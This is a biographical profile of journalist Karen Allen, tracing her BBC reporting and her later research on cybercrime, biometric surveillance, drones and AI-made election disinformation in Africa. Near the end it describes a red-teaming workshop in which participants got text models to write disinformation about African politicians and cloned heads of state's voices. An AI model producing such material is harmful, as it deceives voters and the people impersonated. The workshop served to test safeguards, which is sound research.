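# Karen Allen: from BBC foreign correspondent to adviser on emerging threats in Africa

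## Reporting for the BBC, to 2019

Karen Allen is a journalist and researcher who reported for the BBC for about 25 years, much of that time from Africa, and now advises on security risks on the continent. The American film actor of the same name is a different person. In June 2019 she joined the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African non-profit security research institute headquartered in Pretoria. She worked there on what the ISS calls emerging threats, which are new security risks such as cybercrime, drones, biometric surveillance and online manipulation. Much of her later work deals with disinformation (false or misleading content spread on purpose) and generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request).

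### Nairobi, Johannesburg, Kabul

Allen held three BBC posts abroad: East Africa correspondent in Nairobi, Southern Africa correspondent in Johannesburg, and Kabul correspondent. *Events by Karen Allen*, a profile on the events website agor.app, lists these titles and dates her departure from the BBC to 2019. It gives no years for the individual posts, and it is unclear where Kabul falls in the sequence. The dates have to be estimated from total years, and the available totals do not quite match.

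According to the Institute for Security Studies' *ISS Staff and Consultants*, Allen had spent the previous 15 years as a senior BBC foreign correspondent in Nairobi and Johannesburg. If those years ended in June 2019, her Nairobi posting began around 2004. A speaker's biography in King's College London's *Conversations with Strategy* also gives nearly 15 years, but includes Afghanistan as well as East and Southern Africa. Her author's note to a journal article gives 13 years in East and Southern Africa. Her time in Kabul may account for the two-year difference, or she may have written the note a year or two before she left the BBC, in which case the 13 years also began in the mid-2000s.

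Allen probably supplied all these biographies herself, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also reuse phrases. For a panel in December 2021, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *State Responses to the Use of Information Technology* again describes her as a BBC correspondent in Nairobi and Johannesburg for "the past 15 years", although she had left more than two years earlier.

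These biographies contain even less about her early career. According to the World Bank's *Karen Allen*, she spent 25 years at BBC News, so she would have started in about 1994, a decade before her Nairobi posting. None of the biographies lists a post from that decade.

### Kenya after the 2007 election

One of her reports from the Nairobi years covers the aftermath of Kenya's worst political violence in decades. Kenya held a presidential election on 27 December 2007, and the opposition leader, Raila Odinga, accused President Mwai Kibaki of rigging it. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting that followed. After weeks of mediation by the former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan, the two men agreed on 28 February 2008 to share power and create a post of prime minister for the opposition, as AFP reported in the Mail & Guardian's *Kenya denies sponsoring post-election violence* (2008).

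In a report for the American public-radio programme The World (2013), Allen described the emergence of vigilantes in Kenya in the year after the coalition took office. Annan's deal had ended the ethnic violence, but human rights groups reported that vigilante violence had taken its place. The web page is dated August 2013, but the reporting must be older, because the coalition had left office by then. The description fits late 2008 or early 2009. The report therefore shows her covering Kenya for the BBC at about the time her biographies suggest.

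Irregular armed groups had been part of the crisis from the start, as had questions about who backed them. In March 2008 the BBC broadcast allegations that senior government figures had met members of the Mungiki, a banned militia, at the president's official residence. The BBC's sources said the officials wanted to hire the militia to defend Kibaki's Kikuyu community in the Rift Valley. A police officer told the BBC that shortly before the killings in Nakuru, his colleagues had orders not to stop a convoy of minibuses packed with men. The government spokesman, Alfred Mutua, called the allegations "preposterous" and pointed out that the army had used helicopters against Kikuyu gangs. AFP's account in the Mail & Guardian names no BBC reporter, so it does not establish whether Allen worked on the story.

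The question of official responsibility went to the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which had jurisdiction because Kenya had ratified its founding treaty in 2005. Prosecutors charged two of Kibaki's allies, Francis Muthaura and Uhuru Kenyatta, with crimes against humanity, including murder, rape and persecution, over attacks on Odinga's supporters. According to International Justice Monitor's *Kenya Cases*, the charges against Muthaura were dropped in March 2013 and those against Kenyatta in December 2014, by which time Kenyatta was president.

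Allen took up the cases in the journal article already mentioned, which NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published. She argued that Kenyan leaders' response to the court, together with the country's resistance to reform of its security services, pointed to an international realignment of principles of justice, "driven by pragmatism". She considered courts of this kind fragile and "virtually impossible" to separate from politics. Her keywords include the global war on terror and al-Shabaab, the Somali Islamist armed group, which suggests she was thinking of Western governments, which wanted Kenya's help against the group while the court was pursuing Kenya's leaders.

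The prosecutor gave a simpler explanation for the collapse of the Kenyatta case. She said that she lacked the evidence to prove it, and complained that the Kenyan government had not cooperated. This is compatible with the counter-terrorism explanation, since a government that its allies need can more safely refuse to cooperate. But the collapse of the case does not by itself show that counter-terrorism played a part.

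### Iraq and the claim about embedding

According to agor.app, Allen was among the first journalists to embed with "defence forces during the Iraq war in 2002", but the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003.

An embedded reporter lives and travels with a military unit, which provides transport, food and protection. In return, the reporter accepts rules about what to publish and when, chiefly to keep positions and coming operations secret. Reporters had long accompanied armies, but American and British commanders organised the practice on a large scale for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Defenders argued that embedded journalists could see the fighting for themselves instead of relying on briefings far behind the lines, and at less risk than if they travelled alone. Critics answered that it is hard to write with detachment about soldiers who are keeping you alive, and that a reporter inside an armoured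 column sees very little of the people it is firing at or of the civilians caught between the two sides.

The simplest reading is that 2002 is a mistake for 2003, but King's College London lists her work in Iraq under 2002, 2004 and 2016, with no entry for 2003. She may have reported from Iraq in 2002, before the war, and joined a military unit later, and a short biography may have combined the two. Or the wrong date may have been copied from one text to another. A mistake seems slightly more likely. It is also unclear which country's forces she accompanied, and the only sources for the year and the phrase "one of the first" are biographical notes.

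According to the profile, embedding also led to a global shift towards round-the-clock news, but that shift was already under way. CNN had covered the 1991 Gulf War live, and the BBC opened a 24-hour news channel in 1997. Embedding made the smaller contribution of supplying these channels with live pictures from the front.

Sources give few details about her other assignments. King's College London says she reported from Libya in 2012, the year after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. The World Bank adds Haiti and much of Europe but doesn't give years. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies says she spent long periods in Afghanistan and Iraq, but she avoids calling herself a war correspondent.

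### The Istanbul summit and a master's degree

The most certain date in Allen's BBC career is 24 May 2016, when she moderated a session in Istanbul on protecting journalists and independent reporting in crises. The United Nations' *As World Humanitarian Summit Concludes, Leaders Pledge to Improve Aid Delivery* lists her as "Karen Allen, Foreign Correspondent for BBC News". The session was part of the World Humanitarian Summit, a two-day UN meeting on how to pay for and deliver emergency aid, with delegations from 173 countries.

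Her panel included the heads of UNESCO and Reporters Without Borders, and journalists who worked in the conditions under discussion. Zaina Erhaim, a Syrian freelancer, said that as a woman and a journalist she could not enter areas controlled by the government or Islamic State. She could only stay in rebel-held territory or cross the border illegally, and she said airport officials abroad treated her as a terrorist. She asked Turkey, the host country, to open its border to Syrian journalists. Christophe Deloire of Reporters Without Borders wanted a special representative of the UN secretary-general to hold states to their promises on press freedom. UNESCO's Irina Bokova pointed instead to progress, including eight UN resolutions in recent years. The United Nations account includes no remarks from Allen, so it is evidence of her standing at the time but not of her views.

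According to the World Bank biography, she moderated at the summit in Istanbul "in 2015 and 2016", but the summit met only once. A preparatory consultation for the World Humanitarian Summit took place in Geneva from 14 to 16 October 2015, according to the consultation's co-chairs, and Allen may have moderated there too. Klewel (2015), a host of conference recordings, does not list her among the speakers for the first day or the opening of the second, but those sessions made up less than half of the programme.

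Near the end of her time at the BBC, Allen went back to university while still working as a correspondent. King's College London's *Karen Allen* (2021), an alumni profile, dates her master's degree in international relations and contemporary war to 2018. She wrote there that she took the degree to supplement her reporting, because she already had the field experience and wanted the intellectual background "to understand better the stories behind the news". She singled out the courses on international humanitarian law, insurgency and counter-insurgency, and intelligence, along with some modules on emerging technology and conflict. She also credited the degree with leading to opportunities at the Harvard Kennedy School and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, and called her move from daily news into policy work "a slight gear change". King's later made her a visiting fellow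 in its Department of War Studies.

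## Cybercrime, biometrics and drones: work at the ISS from 2019

Allen joined the Institute for Security Studies (ISS) in 2019 as "Senior Research Advisor: Emerging threats in Africa", a post in the office of the executive director. The institute started new work on technology and cyber threats that year, according to its *Annual Review 2019*. According to her World Bank biography, she led the emerging threats programme and advised policymakers on cybercrime and the unintended effects of new technologies. She also wrote, did research and ran training.

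Allen's title changed from senior research adviser to consultant in 2021 or the last weeks of 2020, but no source gives the exact date. She was still a senior research adviser at a seminar on 2 December 2020, according to ENACT (2020), the organised-crime project described below. In December 2021 the Africa Center for Strategic Studies introduced her as a senior consultant, and at about the same time she chaired the Institute for Security Studies seminar *Africa and global cyberdiplomacy* as a consultant. She also signed her *Houthis in Somalia* (2025) as a consultant, and the ISS staff page of November 2026 gives the same title.

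Allen was a visiting fellow at King's College London by November 2020. A King's event page lists her as a visiting professor, but it uses "visiting fellows" and "Visiting Professors" interchangeably for guests in the series. Visiting fellow is the safer title because her ISS biographies use it consistently.

### Cyber awareness

The Institute for Security Studies (ISS) published Allen's article on cyber awareness, *Is Africa cybercrime-savvy?*, within her first month. The article is dated 26 June 2019 by ENACT, an EU-funded project on organised crime that the ISS runs with INTERPOL and the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime. She asked how well African states had prepared for cyber-dependent crimes, which cannot exist without computers, and cyber-enabled crimes, which are old crimes, such as money laundering, that criminals now commit with new tools.

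Some of her evidence consists of attack counts. The security firm Kaspersky Lab counted 13,842 cyber attacks a day in South Africa, and Kenya's communications regulator reported 9 million malware attacks in the last three months of 2018. These numbers are hard to interpret because Kaspersky sells protection against the attacks it counts, and attack counts are a poor guide to how many people lost money. A senior official at South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority said that police had never referred a major data breach to it, perhaps because there had been none or because the police had missed them.

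Her evidence on the law is firmer. Only four African states had ratified the African Union's 2014 treaty on cyber security and data protection, known as the Malabo Convention. Five had adopted the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, and South Africa preferred to act on its own. By January 2022, Allen counted eight ratifications of the Malabo Convention, which came into force in 2023 after the fifteenth state ratified it.

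She recommended building cyber awareness into business, diplomacy, security and the fight against poverty, which is uncontroversial but hard to act on. The article's warning has held up better than this advice. The prosecution official thought a major attack on South Africa might be "a matter of time", and in July 2021 hackers disrupted Transnet, the state company that operates the country's main ports. Allen returned to cybercrime in October 2026 with an article on AI-enabled attacks.

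### Is Africa a testing ground for biometrics?

Biometric surveillance means monitoring people through physical features that identify them, such as faces or fingerprints. Allen took up the subject in July 2020, after several American companies withdrew facial recognition products following the killing of George Floyd. In Polity's *Future of facial recognition technology in Africa* (2020), she asked whether African leaders had taken note and whether they would have rules in place before rolling out the technology.

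Much depends on how the software finds a match. In one-to-one authentication it compares a face with a single document, such as an identity card, and the person has to consent first. Facial recognition compares a face with a whole database, and the person may never know. Allen's main worries were about these databases:

- Hackers could steal or alter the data. Kenya's proposed Huduma Namba digital identity scheme would have kept everyone's data in one place, so a single break-in could expose all of it.
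- Governments could put the data to new uses, which critics call function creep. In Uganda, where Huawei had installed facial recognition cameras, there were reports that the authorities might use them to track opposition politicians.
- The software makes more mistakes with people of colour.

She suggested regular audits of the databases, stronger cybersecurity checks, algorithms suited to the local population, and a place for biometrics in UN talks on cybersecurity. The article does not resolve a conflict between reducing bias and protecting privacy. An algorithm that works well on South African faces needs a large collection of images of those faces, and gathering more of this data increases the threat to privacy.

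Four months later, Allen published a longer paper with Isel van Zyl, an ISS research officer. *Who's watching who?* (Allen and van Zyl, 2020) used Kenya and South Africa as case studies. Allen and van Zyl accepted that biometrics can reduce fraud and help an economy grow, but warned that criminals could exploit networked data for money. Their main claim was that African countries with weak regulation "could become testing grounds" for new biometric technologies.

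A testing ground is more than a market, so the claim holds only if the technology is unfinished when it arrives. The developer must also learn something from using it there, which usually means that data or results go back to the company. And weak rules must be part of the attraction, by letting the developer do something in Nairobi or Harare that it could not easily do at home.

There is some evidence that data goes back to the suppliers. In her 2022 report on cyber diplomacy, Allen cited a 2018 article in *Foreign Policy* when she wrote that Chinese suppliers had access to Zimbabwe's data under their commercial arrangements and might use it to develop products. This motive is at least plausible, because data on African faces would help to improve systems that misidentify black people.

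I find less support for the idea that weak rules are the attraction.

In 2022, Allen said Huawei and Hikvision had succeeded in Africa because they had positioned themselves as cheaper than their competitors. Chinese companies have little need to go abroad for permissive rules on public cameras, since China's own rules are permissive.

Purchases since then also look more like ordinary sales than experiments. In 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, published a study of surveillance systems in 11 African countries, all of which had used Chinese technology, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026) reported that Nigeria had spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and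 Kenya $219 million. Mauritius fits the testing-ground theory poorly. This island of about 1.3 million people was the second-largest buyer, although it had joined both the Malabo and Budapest conventions and Allen counted it among Africa's leading cyber powers.

The narrower worry, that surveillance would spread faster than legal protection, has held up well. The 2026 study's researchers warned that opposition politicians and independent journalists were at high risk of state tracking, according to IPS News, and found that Mozambique had put smart cameras where the opposition was concentrated. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, from the American privacy group EPIC, points out that nobody has the means to audit the data and algorithms of the camera system that Huawei and the telecoms company Safaricom built in Kenya.

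In South Africa, by contrast, private companies did most of the development, according to the Legal Resources Centre's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology in South Africa* (2024). Biometric Update's *A 2020 court fight in South Africa* recounts how the High Court sided with the camera company Vumacam in a dispute over where such cameras could go. By August 2025 facial recognition had spread to shopping malls and gated estates, according to the Mail & Guardian's *South Africa is sleepwalking into becoming a surveillance state* (2025). South Africa passed its data protection act in 2013, so "weak regulation" has to include existing laws that do little to restrain anyone.

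Allen and Eleonore Pauwels, a specialist in AI and other dual-use technologies, also wrote about the databases behind identity schemes. They noted that governments usually justify central biometric databases by citing efficiency and wider access to services, and called for robust accountability. But according to Polity's *Biometric IDs are being rolled out in Africa* (2026), African governments increasingly use biometric IDs to decide who gets services at all, which makes it difficult to opt out.

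### Digital vigilantism

Allen's second paper with van Zyl, *Digital vigilantism, social media and cyber criminality*, appeared on 24 November 2020. Digital vigilantism is the organised shaming or hounding on social media of someone who an online community believes has broken its norms. It often involves doxing, the publication of a person's private details without consent. Allen and van Zyl examined how this behaviour worked in South Africa and Kenya and what it had to do with organised crime.

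A team at the Institute for Security Studies followed South African Twitter conversations about foreigners from January to May 2020, during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Allen reported in the institute's *When digital vigilantism turns into cybercrime* that one in ten posts on the subject called for action, such as hounding or doxing a target. Users accused foreigners of taking jobs, selling drugs and spreading the virus. In one case they tried to track down a Chinese national whom they blamed for bringing Covid-19 to the Free State province. The figure covers posts on one heated subject on one platform, so it doesn't measure how common vigilantism was on South African social media as a whole.

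Kenyan users, by contrast, mostly shamed police officers over brutality, according to the summary of *Digital Vigilantism, Social Media and Cyber Criminality* (2020). They usually wanted to hold the police to account without replacing them, whereas some South African users seemed to want to take over police work. In both countries, influential accounts used their existing networks to spread messages further, sometimes with fake videos.

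The link to organised crime is the weakest part of Allen's argument. She reasons that doxing exposes personal details, that criminals trade in stolen identities, and that a victim of doxing may therefore become a victim of fraud. This is plausible, but her article gives no case of this happening.

She wanted policymakers to widen their understanding of cybercrime to include information operations, meaning organised attempts to manipulate what people believe, and she wanted police to learn the early signs of a vigilante campaign. Governments could use a wider definition against critics, including the Kenyans who were exposing police violence. Allen partly recognised this danger. She objected that a Kenyan bill requiring bloggers to register raised questions of surveillance and censorship, and she asked police to respect freedom of expression. But she did not say how to separate information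 operations from legitimate criticism. She later returned to the South African side of the subject in a Daily Maverick article with Lizette Lancaster and Thato Machabaphala, and to Kenyan social media in her study of the country's 2022 election.

### Cyber diplomacy

In cyber diplomacy, governments try to agree on rules for how states and others behave in cyberspace, and to share the benefits of digital technology fairly. In *Cyber diplomacy and Africa's digital development*, Allen (2022) asked how African states could get more out of these negotiations. She had little academic work to build on, so she relied on closed round tables and meetings with nearly 20 experts, including officials and diplomats from Mauritius, Kenya and South Africa and foreign diplomats posted in Africa.

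A senior regional official told Allen that cyber superpowers treated Africans as "junior partners" who made up the numbers in coalitions, but Western diplomats told her that African states had a strong position and needed to recognise it. She partly agreed with both. The continent has 54 votes in the UN General Assembly and a young, growing population of technology customers, but its states rarely take a common position. One diplomat told her that Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and Mauritius were "all working in isolation".

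She therefore proposed that the more digitally advanced states act as "cyber champions" and work out common positions before major talks. She also wanted the African Union to encourage members to separate trade from cyber diplomacy, because a government that depends on a foreign supplier may go easy on that supplier's country when it negotiates rules on surveillance. But she also advised using Africa's consumer power as leverage, which links trade to rules. The two recommendations are compatible only if African states bargain as a bloc, which they find very difficult, according to the report's own evidence. Allen recognised a related risk that champions might become gatekeepers with their own trade interests, and suggested that other states watch them closely.

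In *Africa must get up to speed on cyber diplomacy*, published by the Institute for Security Studies, Allen urged African delegates to put forward their priorities at talks on a new UN cybercrime treaty, due to open in New York on 17 January 2022. Rights groups feared that the treaty's main backers would define cybercrime broadly enough to threaten free expression, and Allen hoped South Africa would lead the resistance. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024.

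### Extremists online

In December 2021, Allen was a panellist at an Africa Center discussion of how states respond when violent extremist groups use information technology. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies (2021) describes itself as a US Department of Defense institution funded by Congress. Another panellist, Murtala Abdullahi, reported on conflict in Nigeria for HumAngle. The programme does not include Allen's remarks. The closest source for her views is a September 2022 article from the Institute for Security Studies, *Terrorists' use of tech in West Africa must be contained* (2022).

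She explained there how groups get around content moderation. Al-Qaeda's North African branch used "beacon" websites to send visitors to smaller platforms, which have fewer moderators. It also used pages that gathered many links to the same material, so removing one copy achieved little. Islamic State's West African branch preferred encrypted messaging apps, and one researcher had counted more than 50 of its Facebook and Telegram accounts. Allen wanted African governments to press technology companies, as Western governments had done after the 2019 Christchurch attack, and to avoid total internet shutdowns, which also silence everyone else.

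### Drones and the Houthis

Allen had examined drones by December 2021, according to her Africa Center for Strategic Studies biography. In the Institute for Security Studies' *Weaponised drones* (October 2022), she asked how governments could keep cheap drones away from armed groups without hampering farms, mines and medical deliveries. Islamic State's most common model had cost as little as $450 on Amazon. She favoured registration and suggested export controls. She conceded that tighter rules would not necessarily stop misuse, but said they could give early warning, for example by flagging bulk orders near a likely target.

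A year later, in the Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons*, she noted that there was still no systematic map of drone use by terrorist groups in Africa and no international database for classifying the threat. The political researcher Kerry Chávez told her that ties to other armed groups were the best predictor of whether a group would start a drone programme. If that is right, registering hobbyists will miss much of the threat, because armed groups learn about drones through networks such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

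In June 2025 she wrote about drones as propaganda. She reported in *Drones in Africa are a new frontier for armed groups* (Daily Maverick, 2025) that about nine African armed groups had acquired military-grade drones. Just owning a drone can make a group look stronger, and the group can use drone footage in its videos, which AI tools can quickly rework into new versions.

Eight days later, in *Houthis in Somalia* for the Institute for Security Studies, Allen asked whether the Houthis would pass drone technology to al-Shabaab and to Islamic State's Somali branch. The Houthis, also called Ansar Allah, are an Iranian-backed armed movement in Yemen that has used drones to attack Red Sea shipping. The Somali groups could get better weapons and training, and in return the Houthis could get money and smuggling routes along a poorly guarded coast. Allen drew on interviews with coastguards in a Carnegie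 Endowment report (2025) for her account of what the Houthis could gain.

There is fairly good evidence of contact between the Houthis and Somali armed groups. UN monitors reported that al-Shabaab's leaders asked the Houthis for advanced weapons and training at meetings in 2024. Officials in Puntland, a region of northern Somalia, seized five suicide drones that the Houthis had sent and arrested seven people with links to the Somali groups. The evidence that al-Shabaab used drones in attacks is weaker, as it had flown them mainly for propaganda and surveillance. Taimur Khan of Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, had not seen the group use first-person-view attack drones, though he thought drones would spread in the region. Islamic State's Somali branch carried out its first recorded drone strikes in January 2025, against Puntland's forces. Those strikes do not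 prove that the Houthis helped, and Allen allowed that the groups might simply have copied one another.

Her article reached military readers through ADF's *Drone Transfers Between Houthis and Somali Terror Groups Threaten Region* (2025), which credited her with the view that Somalia and its neighbours must strengthen their air defences. In her article, her ISS colleague Timothy Walker made that point, predicting that they would have to spend more. By October, ADF's *Ongoing Houthi Support of Somali Terror Groups Threatens Regional Stability* (2025) reported that al-Shabaab had deployed more drones in early 2025 while retaking large areas from the Somali government.

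## Elections and AI-made disinformation, 2022 to 2025

In Kenya's presidential election of 9 August 2022, William Ruto beat Raila Odinga, whom the outgoing president, Uhuru Kenyatta, had backed. Researchers were watching for foreign interference online. The British firm Cambridge Analytica had worked for Kenyatta in earlier elections, and Russia was running disinformation campaigns in Mali. But two days after the Supreme Court upheld Ruto's victory, Allen wrote in the Institute for Security Studies' *Just who is stirring up disinformation in Africa?* (2022) that the campaign had revealed a growing industry of Kenyan influencers, whom politicians hired for their online following. Some worked for opposing candidates at the same time.

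### The market for hashtags in Kenya

Allen published the full study, *A question of influence?*, on 3 July 2023 with Jean le Roux, a disinformation researcher who covers sub-Saharan Africa, and Bonface Beti, a security analyst based in Kenya. It examined Kenyan social media before, during and after the vote. The team analysed more than eight million Facebook and Twitter documents and interviewed influencers and others familiar with the influencer trade.

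Allen reported in the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa, beware the dangers that digital influence poses for elections* that someone who supported a campaign could earn about $1,000 to $2,000 per tweet, and similar amounts for creating hashtags and promoting agreed messages. The interviewees described a tiered market, so these were probably the rates for well-known accounts. The figures also come from people in the trade, who have a reason to quote high prices. The Standard's *Educate Kenyans about disinformation to reduce manipulation of voters* gives a figure of up to $7,000 per hashtag, but credits it to Botometer, a tool that estimates whether an account is automated and has no data on prices, so that figure is best disregarded.

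Many of the sellers had no particular interest in politics. They normally promoted consumer products and switched to candidates for the election season, mainly for the money, according to The Elephant's *Rise in Disinformation and Influence Operations* (2024). They often worked in groups and paid university students to help spread a message.

In a typical campaign, influencers enlarged their networks through follow trains, in which users agree to follow one another. They then launched a hashtag for a client or took over a popular one, which is called hashjacking. Hired students, fake accounts and simple bots repeated the hashtag. If it began to trend, ordinary users and journalists joined in without knowing that somebody had paid for it.

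Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, is the practice of passing off a paid or coordinated campaign as a spontaneous, grass-roots movement. The individual messages need not be false. A thousand posts praising a candidate may contain only sincere opinions, but they mislead readers about how many people hold those opinions and why they are posting. Astroturfing is hard for fact-checkers to address because they check individual claims, and the deception lies in the coordination.

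The team found that bots had supported both Ruto and Odinga. It is harder to establish who ordered them, since a bot that praises a candidate may belong to the campaign, a contractor or an enthusiastic supporter. The same difficulty affects the finding that most operations were domestic, because posts can show that an account is Kenyan and coordinates with others, but rarely show where the money came from. Allen had recognised this in 2022, when she wrote that foreign states might also hire local influencers. Still, the interviews and the data both pointed to Kenyan politicians as the main customers.

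Ruto's supporters spread a "deep state" story in which a corrupt government had captured the media, police and courts. This helped to distance Ruto from an administration in which he had served as deputy president. A campaign called the Hustler Nation Intelligence Bureau urged its online members to name and shame alleged enemies of the state. Allen thought that, at its extremes, this amounted to digital vigilantism, the subject of her 2020 paper with van Zyl.

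High prices show what clients thought influence was worth, but they don't measure how many votes it changed. Kenya also had some protection against false claims about the count. Agbele points out in *Disinformation in Kenya's 2022 election* that the electoral commission put polling station results online as they came in, so others could add them up themselves.

### Lessons for South Africa

The Institute for Security Studies (ISS) launched the study at a seminar on 8 August 2023, which it recorded as *Impact of digital influence on Africa's elections* (2023). The South African journalist Ferial Haffajee moderated, and Allen and le Roux spoke alongside Allan Cheboi of Code for Africa, a civic technology organisation. In the ISS's *Risks of digital influence*, Allen set out lessons for South Africa, which was due to vote the following year.

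Allen thought South Africa was exposed. It had more than 25 million social media users, over twice as many as Kenya, and influencers could exploit its divisions over race, gender and class. Bell Pottinger, a British public relations firm, had already used fake Twitter accounts to stir up racial tension there on behalf of the Gupta brothers. Kenyan influencers might sell their skills abroad, and Russia had the expertise and, in le Roux's view, an interest in keeping the African National Congress in power.

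Her main hope was the country's strong professional press, although she warned journalists that they could spread an engineered hashtag just by reporting that it was trending. She also wanted civil society groups to start looking for fake accounts well before the vote. Cheboi said the obstacle, in his experience in Kenya, was that there was more money for influencers than for the people trying to expose them.

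In the Institute for Security Studies' *Elections will reveal SA's exposure to digital influence as a service*, written shortly before South Africa voted in May 2024, Allen named two things to watch. One was AI-made deepfakes, which are fake audio or video clips of people saying or doing things they did not. The other was the coordinated manipulation of what users see, through methods already used in Kenya.

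The deepfakes turned out to be a small part of the problem. Voters could report suspect content on Real 411, a website run by the non-profit Media Monitoring Africa. It received about 250 complaints, seven of them about AI content. Seven is a minimum, because the site relied on users to notice and report fakes. The most widely shared item was a fake endorsement by Donald Trump of uMkhonto weSizwe, the new party of former president Jacob Zuma, made from a 2017 television interview. It circulated mostly among people who already supported the party.

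In a follow-up report, *Under the influence?*, Allen and le Roux studied South Africa's May 2024 election. False content about electoral institutions and the voting process had begun to circulate long before voting day, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *How did online disinformation shape South Africa's May 2024 election?* One prominent influencer said Russian agents had paid him up to R50 (about $2.70) for each post he liked. The institute's *Africa's democracies must guard against local online influencer networks* reports this claim but adds that nobody could verify it independently.

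Allen later wrote that professional journalism had been a defence against disinformation in this election. She had hoped for this in 2023, but her claim is difficult to test because there was no comparable election with a weaker press.

### Europe and Africa compared

Allen and Christopher Nehring, a German disinformation researcher and journalist, wrote *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa* (2025) for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS), a German political foundation. Nehring covered Europe and Allen covered Africa. They reviewed existing studies, press reports, surveys and laws, and interviewed experts. They did not collect new social media data or search for undiscovered cases.

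The study covers more than 100 cases. Allen and Nehring say that over 70 appear in the main table, which leaves out cases they attribute to Russia. The numbering suggests both figures are slightly lower, because the separate Russian table runs from 69 to 93. Many rows contain several deepfakes, images or websites, so the total depends on what counts as one case.

How much AI disinformation these cases represent is unknown, for three reasons:

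- Detectors make mistakes in both directions. They miss some AI content and flag some human work as artificial, and people without software do worse.
- Researchers usually find a fake only after it has spread widely. Material that stays in a closed group may never come to their attention.
- African researchers lack access to platform data. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to open data to researchers, but their African colleagues have no similar right.

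Allen and Nehring discuss these problems openly, but calling their cases a "representative choice" is too strong. The cases are the ones people noticed, and a clumsy video of a celebrity is more likely to be noticed than a thousand competent comments under news articles. The collection is good evidence of what kinds of AI disinformation exist, but not of how common each kind is.

After the September 2022 coup in Burkina Faso, videos appeared in which supposed pan-Africanists urged citizens to support the junta. The speakers were avatars from Synthesia, a commercial service for training and marketing videos. Some people suspected the Russian mercenary group Wagner, but nobody established a link. In Sudan's civil war, an anonymous TikTok account posted recordings in what seemed to be a cloned voice of the former ruler Omar al-Bashir. Researchers at Clemson University found a network of accounts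 that used ChatGPT to write large numbers of posts supporting Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. They could tell the text was AI-made because the operators had accidentally left some of their instructions in the posts.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake without using any AI. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. In Sudan, supporters of the army claimed that recordings of the rival commander Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, were AI-generated and that he was dead. A forensic investigation found the recordings authentic.

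Before the November 2024 election in Mauritius, somebody leaked phone calls involving politicians, police officers, journalists and diplomats. In one call, a senior police officer allegedly asked a doctor to change a report on a death in custody. The authorities dismissed the leaks as AI fakes, then suspended access to social media. The prime minister lost the election, which most people had expected him to win.

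Allen and Nehring consider this the only African election in which AI disinformation seems to have made a decisive difference, through a government excuse that backfired. The case shows that governments can use this excuse and that it can fail. But it doesn't show that the excuse decided the election, because voters had other reasons to turn against the government, including the content of the calls and the shutdown.

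### Similarities, differences and recommendations

Allen and Nehring found smaller differences between the continents than they had expected. Every form of AI disinformation in their classification, from fake news websites to automated accounts, had appeared on both. The people behind it mostly used the same popular commercial tools, and the amount was rising. On both continents, people used deepfakes more often for fraud and sexual humiliation, usually of women, than for politics. Cheapfakes, which are crude edits or old videos with a false caption, were still more common than AI fakes.

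AI disinformation appeared to be rarer in Africa. Allen and Nehring acknowledge that this may reflect a lack of data and investigation, but they also suggest reasons why it may actually be rarer. Mobile data is expensive, popular AI tools handle many African languages poorly, and a campaign can reach people more cheaply through places of worship and personal networks. Attributing disinformation to Russia was also harder in Africa. Europe had responded mainly with legislation, while African countries had relied more on civil society, with projects such as Real 411 and the fact-checking organisation Africa Check.

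The recommendation best supported by these findings is that African governments should press platforms for data, because without it nobody can tell whether the problem is small or just hidden. They also wanted African states to negotiate with technology companies from common positions, as Allen had already proposed for cyber diplomacy. They recommended that digital-literacy campaigns include journalists, lawmakers, prosecutors and police, and use examples from the platforms people use, such as WhatsApp. They also recommended that researchers learn more African history and guard against finding foreign interference simply because they are looking for it.

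Other proposals also carry risks. Allen and Nehring wanted governments to treat disinformation as a threat to national security while respecting human rights. They also noted that African citizens expect the state to lead the fight, although the state is a major source of disinformation. A government like that of Mauritius could use a security mandate to justify another shutdown. They also thought AI companies would have to store and analyse users' prompts to catch professional propagandists. They asked for strict privacy rules, but the records would also help a government that wanted to identify its critics.

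### The workshop of 4 November 2024

Allen and Nehring had the impression that AI companies' election safeguards worked for American politics and a handful of world leaders, but not for much else. To test this, they held a workshop at the KAS media programme's offices in Johannesburg on 4 November 2024, with most participants online. The workshop used red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The participants were journalists, researchers and students with no expertise in AI or computer science, but most had worked on disinformation in Africa. They tried popular text, image and voice generators, first with set tasks and then with their own, and recorded the results.

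All the text models could produce material usable for disinformation about African elections or politicians. They refused the most direct requests, but their safeguards were noticeably weaker on African topics than on Western ones. The filters seemed to recognise prominent people and parties in the G7 countries and the European Union much more reliably than African ones. Participants also cloned the voices of several African heads of state.

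The voice tools protected Donald Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, but not members of the German government, which complicates the contrast between Africa and the West. Protection may therefore have been limited to a few globally famous people. African politicians would then be unprotected more often, but most European politicians would be unprotected too.

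Allen and Nehring describe the workshop as preliminary and neither representative nor comprehensive. They lacked the time and people to find out where the safeguards began to fail, and they give no refusal rates. Repeating the same requests many times for matched African and Western politicians, and counting the refusals, would be a firmer test. Participants thought subtle, nearly true stories were more dangerous than blatant lies. This is plausible, but nobody tested the material on an audience.

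The results are for products from late 2024, which the companies have since replaced, so they do not show how well current models protect African politicians. The cause of the gap may remain, however, because a company that tests its safeguards mainly on American elections will mostly find and fix failures related to those elections.

### How much of this is an AI problem?

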